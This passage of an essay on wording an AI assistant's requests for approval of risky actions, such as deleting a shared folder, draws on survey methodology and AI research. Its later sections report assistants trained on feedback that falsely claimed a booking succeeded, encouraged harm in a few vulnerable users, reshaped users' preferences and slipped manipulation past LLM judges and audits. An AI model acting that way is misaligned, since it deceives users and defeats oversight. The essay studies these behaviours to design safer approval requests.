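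Making a model more consistent can make it less accurate. Hwang and colleagues developed a method that steers a model's internal calculations towards values the model has stated for itself. With this method, Llama changed 13% of its decisions instead of 29%. But on conflicts between personal obligations, Mistral's accuracy after value-laden rewording fell by 19 points to 42%, while Qwen's rose by 6 points.

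Researchers could measure accuracy in these tests because they had an answer key. An operator can build a similar key for the factual parts of a review, such as whether a backup exists or whether a command deletes files. No such key exists for whether the worker minds losing the folder, and a reviewer trained on the worker's answers could consistently reproduce the effects of wording.

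## Designing questions about side effects

Expertise and AI reviewers don't reliably remove the effects of wording, timing and options, so the question's design matters a lot. The three views of why an answer changes lead to different advice. If the worker already has an attitude to losing the folder, the designer should test the question until it measures that attitude. If the worker forms an objection while answering, the designer should help them form it carefully and leave room to revise it. If the wording carries hints, the assistant should state them openly.

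### Testing the question before using it

Much of the most detailed advice on testing comes from the dispute over the Exxon Valdez oil spill. After consultants for Exxon challenged the use of surveys to value environmental damage, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) convened a panel of experts. In 1993 the panel concluded that a survey could give a court a useful starting point, but only if its designers followed strict safeguards and could show that it worked. Several of the safeguards would suit an AI assistant's requests:

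- Describe the change accurately, then check that people understood the description and believed it.
- Remind people of the alternatives immediately before the main question.
- Offer a "no answer" option and ask those who choose it why. Some people will be indifferent, some will need more information and some will be bored. An assistant should show the second group a list of the files, and it has learned nothing from the third.
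- Ask everyone else why they said yes or no. A worker who approves a deletion "because there's a backup", when there isn't one, has approved something else.
- Show that answers respond to the size of the damage.
- If a design choice is unclear, pick the version likely to produce the lower valuation, because people tend to overstate what they would pay. Since people also tend to say yes to requests, an assistant's designer should pick the version likely to win fewer approvals.

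The panel saw no mechanical way to correct answers for wording afterwards, so an operator can't correct the results of a "clear out" question by subtracting a fixed number of points from its approval rate.

*Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2017) updated this advice after two more decades of research. The twelve researchers included people from both sides of the dispute over Exxon's bird survey. They still favour presenting the question as a vote on a proposal, but say that researchers never widely adopted the panel's recommendation to interview people in person. As a rough minimum, they recommend four to six focus groups for most surveys, and more when the subject is unfamiliar. Because people in a focus group influence one another, designers may also need cognitive interviews, in which one person at a time explains how they understand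 the question. A pilot survey should follow where possible.

Interviews can catch misunderstandings that comparing two wordings would miss. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can pass every consistency check while answering a different question from the one intended. Likewise, a worker who thinks that deleted files go to a recycle bin may approve the action whether the question says "delete" or "clear out". An interviewer would discover this belief by asking, "Where will the files be tomorrow?"

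This kind of testing takes time, so it suits a request that thousands of people will see, but it can't be done in advance for a sentence that a model composes on the spot.

### Answers that people can take back

Better measurement won't help if the worker has no attitude to measure. A designer who expects people to form their preferences as they answer could follow a "building code" for constructing preferences and divide the decision into parts, but most requests don't justify the effort. An easier safeguard is for the assistant to treat the answer as provisional, delay any step it can't undo, and ask again if it learns something relevant.

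Existing designs often make answers hard to take back. Michael and Roesner found that only six of the 21 permission systems they reviewed clearly let users change or withdraw a permission. Two others learned from users' decisions but gave them no way to reverse what the system had learned. Among commercial agents, Anthropic's Claude Cowork did not let users withdraw access to a folder within the app. As far as Michael and Roesner could tell in mid-2026, users had to do so through the computer's operating system or uninstall the app.

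Files in a recycle bin usually still take up space on the drive, so the assistant can't free the space while keeping the folder recoverable there. But it can schedule the deletion for shortly before the space is needed.

Supporters of the measurement view would add that a second answer isn't automatically better than the first. A worker may change their mind because they learned something, such as when a colleague mentions an old contract, or only because the second request sounded more alarming.

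### Stating the facts and the doubts

If "clear out" suggests a check that the assistant hasn't made, the assistant should say what it did check: "Nobody has opened these files for two years, but I haven't read them." Johnston and colleagues similarly warn survey designers that presenting a risky outcome as certain can distort people's valuations. They also avoid words such as "high" and "low" unless respondents know what they mean, so the assistant should replace "takes up a lot of space" with a figure the worker can interpret.

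The assistant can also state both what would be lost and what would remain, for example that deletion would remove 600 of the drive's 30,000 files and leave 29,400. The experiments on the disease problem suggest that this reduces the effect of wording but may not remove it.

Longer requests may also get less attention. Johnston and colleagues note that unnecessary detail tires respondents, and many people already click through short prompts. The facts most likely to change the answer, such as a missing backup, should therefore be hard to overlook.

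Stating the facts also makes it safer to standardise the wording. If an assistant reliably wrote "clear out" only about junk, an operator who banned the phrase would remove a useful clue, so the assistant should instead say why it thinks the folder contains junk.

### Approval under every wording

A designer who can't tell which wording is best could test several. One illustrative rule, which is not an established method, is to treat a change as permitted only if the person approves it under every wording tested.

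The rule has a precedent in economics. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes, roughly, that a person unambiguously chooses one option over another if they never pick the other when the first is available. When someone's choice depends on the wording, this criterion doesn't determine which option is better for them. The rule treats the person as objecting in such cases.

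Suppose 80 of 100 workers would approve a request to "clear out" the folder and 50 would approve a request to "delete" it, with the same facts stated in both. Then between 30 and 50 workers would approve both requests. The upper limit is the 50 who approve "delete". Since only 20 workers refuse "clear out", at least 30 of those 50 must approve it too.

| | Wording moves people in one direction only | Wording moves as many people as possible |
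|---|---|---|
| Approve both | 50 | 30 |
| Approve only "clear out" | 30 | 50 |
| Approve only "delete" | 0 | 20 |
| Refuse both | 20 | 0 |

In the first case the rule adds no protection, because asking only the "delete" question would permit the same 50 deletions. The rule adds protection only if some people accept "delete" but refuse "clear out", perhaps because they distrust the softer phrase. A split ballot can't show how many people do this, so the operator would have to ask the same people both questions, preferably weeks apart.

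Even then, it would be risky to guess what the people who switch really want. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show that researchers can learn about the preferences of people who choose consistently under some plausible assumptions. To extend the result to everyone, they also need to know how people's preferences relate to their sensitivity to wording. In the first case, 50 of the 70 consistent workers (71%) approve, but the 30 who switch may be quite different, for instance because they know less about the folder.

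The cost is easiest to see in the second case. Suppose the operator first asks everyone about "delete", then asks the 50 who approve about "clear out". This adds 50 questions and blocks 20 deletions. Suppose that 5 of those deletions would have destroyed something the team needed and the other 15 would have been harmless. If each extra question takes half a minute and each needless refusal costs 10 minutes of finding space elsewhere, the rule is worth using when

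5 × minutes lost per harmful deletion > (15 × 10) + (50 × 0.5) = 175

so a harmful deletion has to cost more than 35 minutes. If someone can restore the files from a backup in 10 minutes, the operator shouldn't bother. If the team would spend a day rebuilding them, the rule easily pays for itself.

Each additional wording increases the chance of a mistaken refusal. If a worker who is content with a deletion has a 5% chance of refusing it by mistake each time they are asked, they will approve it under both of two wordings 90% of the time, but under all five of five wordings only 77% of the time. People asked the same thing five times would also start to ignore the questions. The operator could therefore test the wordings on a sample in advance and repeat questions only for changes that nobody can reverse.

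The rule also assumes that keeping the folder is the safe choice. If a full drive would stop the whole team from working, refusing to delete the folder also does harm.

### An assistant that gains from a yes

An assistant trained to win approval may come to favour whichever wording gets approved most often, even without any intent to deceive. Suppose it starts by writing "clear out" and "delete" equally often in its requests, and people approve 80% of the "clear out" requests and 50% of the "delete" requests. In each round of training, the next version copies the mix of wordings in the approved requests. Each round multiplies the odds of "clear out" by 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6, so the assistant writes "clear out" 91% of the time after five rounds and 99% after ten. It would also come to favour asking late on a Friday, or listing a drastic alternative next to the deletion, if those choices won more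 approvals.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, to win positive feedback from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the users couldn't see the error. Users tended to respond badly when told about it, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

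In another task, users described problems to a therapy chatbot. Even when only 2% of users would reward the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour, it learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while giving the rest appropriate advice. When the researchers had the trained models write out their reasoning, some of it looked like deliberate manipulation, but the most striking parts were excuses for whatever training had rewarded. The researchers had designed the simulated feedback to be exploitable, so the experiment shows that training can produce this behaviour but not how often it does.

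An AI can also gain by changing what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories but would want to see them if he became a conspiracy theorist. The first conspiracy theory scores −100 by Bob's present standards, but it also converts him, so each later one scores +100. From the third round on, an AI trained to maximise Bob's satisfaction at each moment does better by converting him. Similarly, an assistant could gain from deleting a worker's old files if the worker resents the deletions at first but then stops caring about old files.

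Carroll and colleagues argue that standard RLHF resembles judging everything by the person's final standards, which leaves even more room for influence. Training an AI to look only a short way ahead solves part of the problem. It removes the reward for converting Bob slowly, but it still rewards clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later. It could reward soft wording for the same reason.

Their own proposal, which they call unambiguous desirability, resembles the every-wording rule. It allows a plan only if

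value of the plan ≥ value of doing nothing

under every set of preferences that the person could come to have. The cost is similar too. In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only plan that passes, and Carroll and colleagues expect the same in many other settings. The two rules protect against different things, however. The every-wording rule covers answers that change with the question, while unambiguous desirability also covers preferences that change with the AI's behaviour.

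Eliezer Yudkowsky listed problems with having a very capable AI check its plans with a user. Some come from limited ability, since the AI may fail to flag a harmful change or the user may fail to recognise the harm. Others arise because the AI is in effect searching for plans that people accept. If users reject one harmful plan, the AI may settle on a similar one whose harm they don't notice. The way it explains plans may shape what users think, and it may learn to keep changes from looking suspicious.

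Yudkowsky also doubted that users could always understand the explanation. A Go-playing program might be unable to explain to a person why a move is bad. If the reasons for concern are that obscure, asking the user for approval achieves nothing, and the designer might as well forbid the action.

### Taking the wording out of the assistant's hands

An operator could write fixed templates for the assistant's questions and let software fill in the facts, such as the number of files and whether a backup exists. This would stop the assistant from using softer wording such as "clear out", and the operator could pretest each template. But the assistant would still choose what to propose, when to ask and which alternatives to show. The template would also omit side effects that nobody foresaw, so it needs a line for what the assistant hasn't checked.

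A second remedy is to have a person or a different model describe the change. The describer should not benefit from the user's approval, and should work from a record of what would happen to the files, not from the assistant's account. Zhong and colleagues' file system, which holds changes back until the user accepts them, could supply such a record. The NOAA panel suggested a similar check for surveys used in lawsuits, with both sides approving the key features in advance. An office could likewise have the colleagues who would lose files approve the description.

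Having a separate model describe side effects to people does not guarantee that the assistant won't learn to manipulate their answers. Williams and colleagues used language models as judges to remove problematic conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the trained model learned subtler manipulation. An assistant trained on people's answers to the describer's requests might similarly learn to propose actions whose side effects the describer makes sound mild.

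The third remedy is an audit in which the operator replaces the assistant's request with a neutral template in a random share of cases. Any drop in approval shows how much the assistant's own wording had raised it. Suppose the operator replaces 5% of requests and the usual approval rate is about 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 10 points, the operator needs about 200 replaced requests, or 4,000 requests in total. A small office, unlike a large company, could not collect that many quickly.

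An audit of averages can miss an assistant that targets a few people. If soft wording raises approval by 50 points among 2% of users and has no effect on the rest, the overall rate rises by only 1 point. The same audit would then need about 20,000 replaced requests out of 400,000. Standard tests may miss the problem too. Williams and colleagues found that their manipulative models often did no worse on tests for flattery and toxic language than they had before training. Operators should therefore also check results separately for the people most likely to be swayed, such as new users.

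Operators also learn little from audits about users who approve everything. Audits work best with templates, which limit what the assistant can vary, and separate descriptions, which limit what it can leave out. None of the three removes the incentive. Operators can weaken it by not using approvals as a training reward, or by basing the reward only on answers to questions the assistant had no part in writing.

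### The folder question, rewritten

The original request was "May I clear out the old shared folder?" A better version might read:

> The shared drive will probably be full by Friday, and then nobody will be able to save new files. The team adds about 20 GB a month. What should I do?
>
> - **Compress other files overnight.** This frees about 25 GB and loses no files.
> - **Permanently delete the old shared folder.** This frees 40 GB. It removes 600 of the drive's 30,000 files, and there is no backup. Nobody has opened them for two years, but I haven't read them. I would delete them at 5 p.m. on Thursday unless you or any of the three colleagues who share the folder objects first.
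> - **Change nothing.**
> - **I'm not sure.** I'll show you the files and delete nothing for now.

| Change | Reason | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| "Permanently delete" replaces "clear out" | The softer phrase can suggest that the files are junk or that some will remain | Experiments on everyday descriptions |
| The request mentions the missing backup and the unread files | People can't object to a loss they don't know about | Reports of AI agents misusing files, and guidance for environmental surveys |
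| It gives both the files removed and the total | One-sided descriptions pull answers in one direction | Experiments on the disease problem |
| It says how much space the team uses | Few people can judge 40 GB on its own (the evaluability problem) | Experiments on hiring and shopping |
| It offers a choice of plans, including no change | A yes/no question invites a yes and leaves people guessing what a no would lead to | Opinion polls and environmental surveys |
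| It offers "I'm not sure" | People without a view may otherwise invent one | Opinion polls |
| It asks first and delays the deletion | People may later approve a loss only because they have got used to it | Studies of road charges and patients |

The request gives the colleagues a chance to object because one worker's consent doesn't cover them.

Listing compression first may make people more likely to choose it, so the operator should vary the order of the two plans. Naming "change nothing" as an option may also make people more likely to choose that. The new version takes about half a minute to read, which is too long for a routine request. If a backup existed, the assistant could use a shorter one: "May I delete the old shared folder (600 files)? You can restore it from the backup for 30 days."
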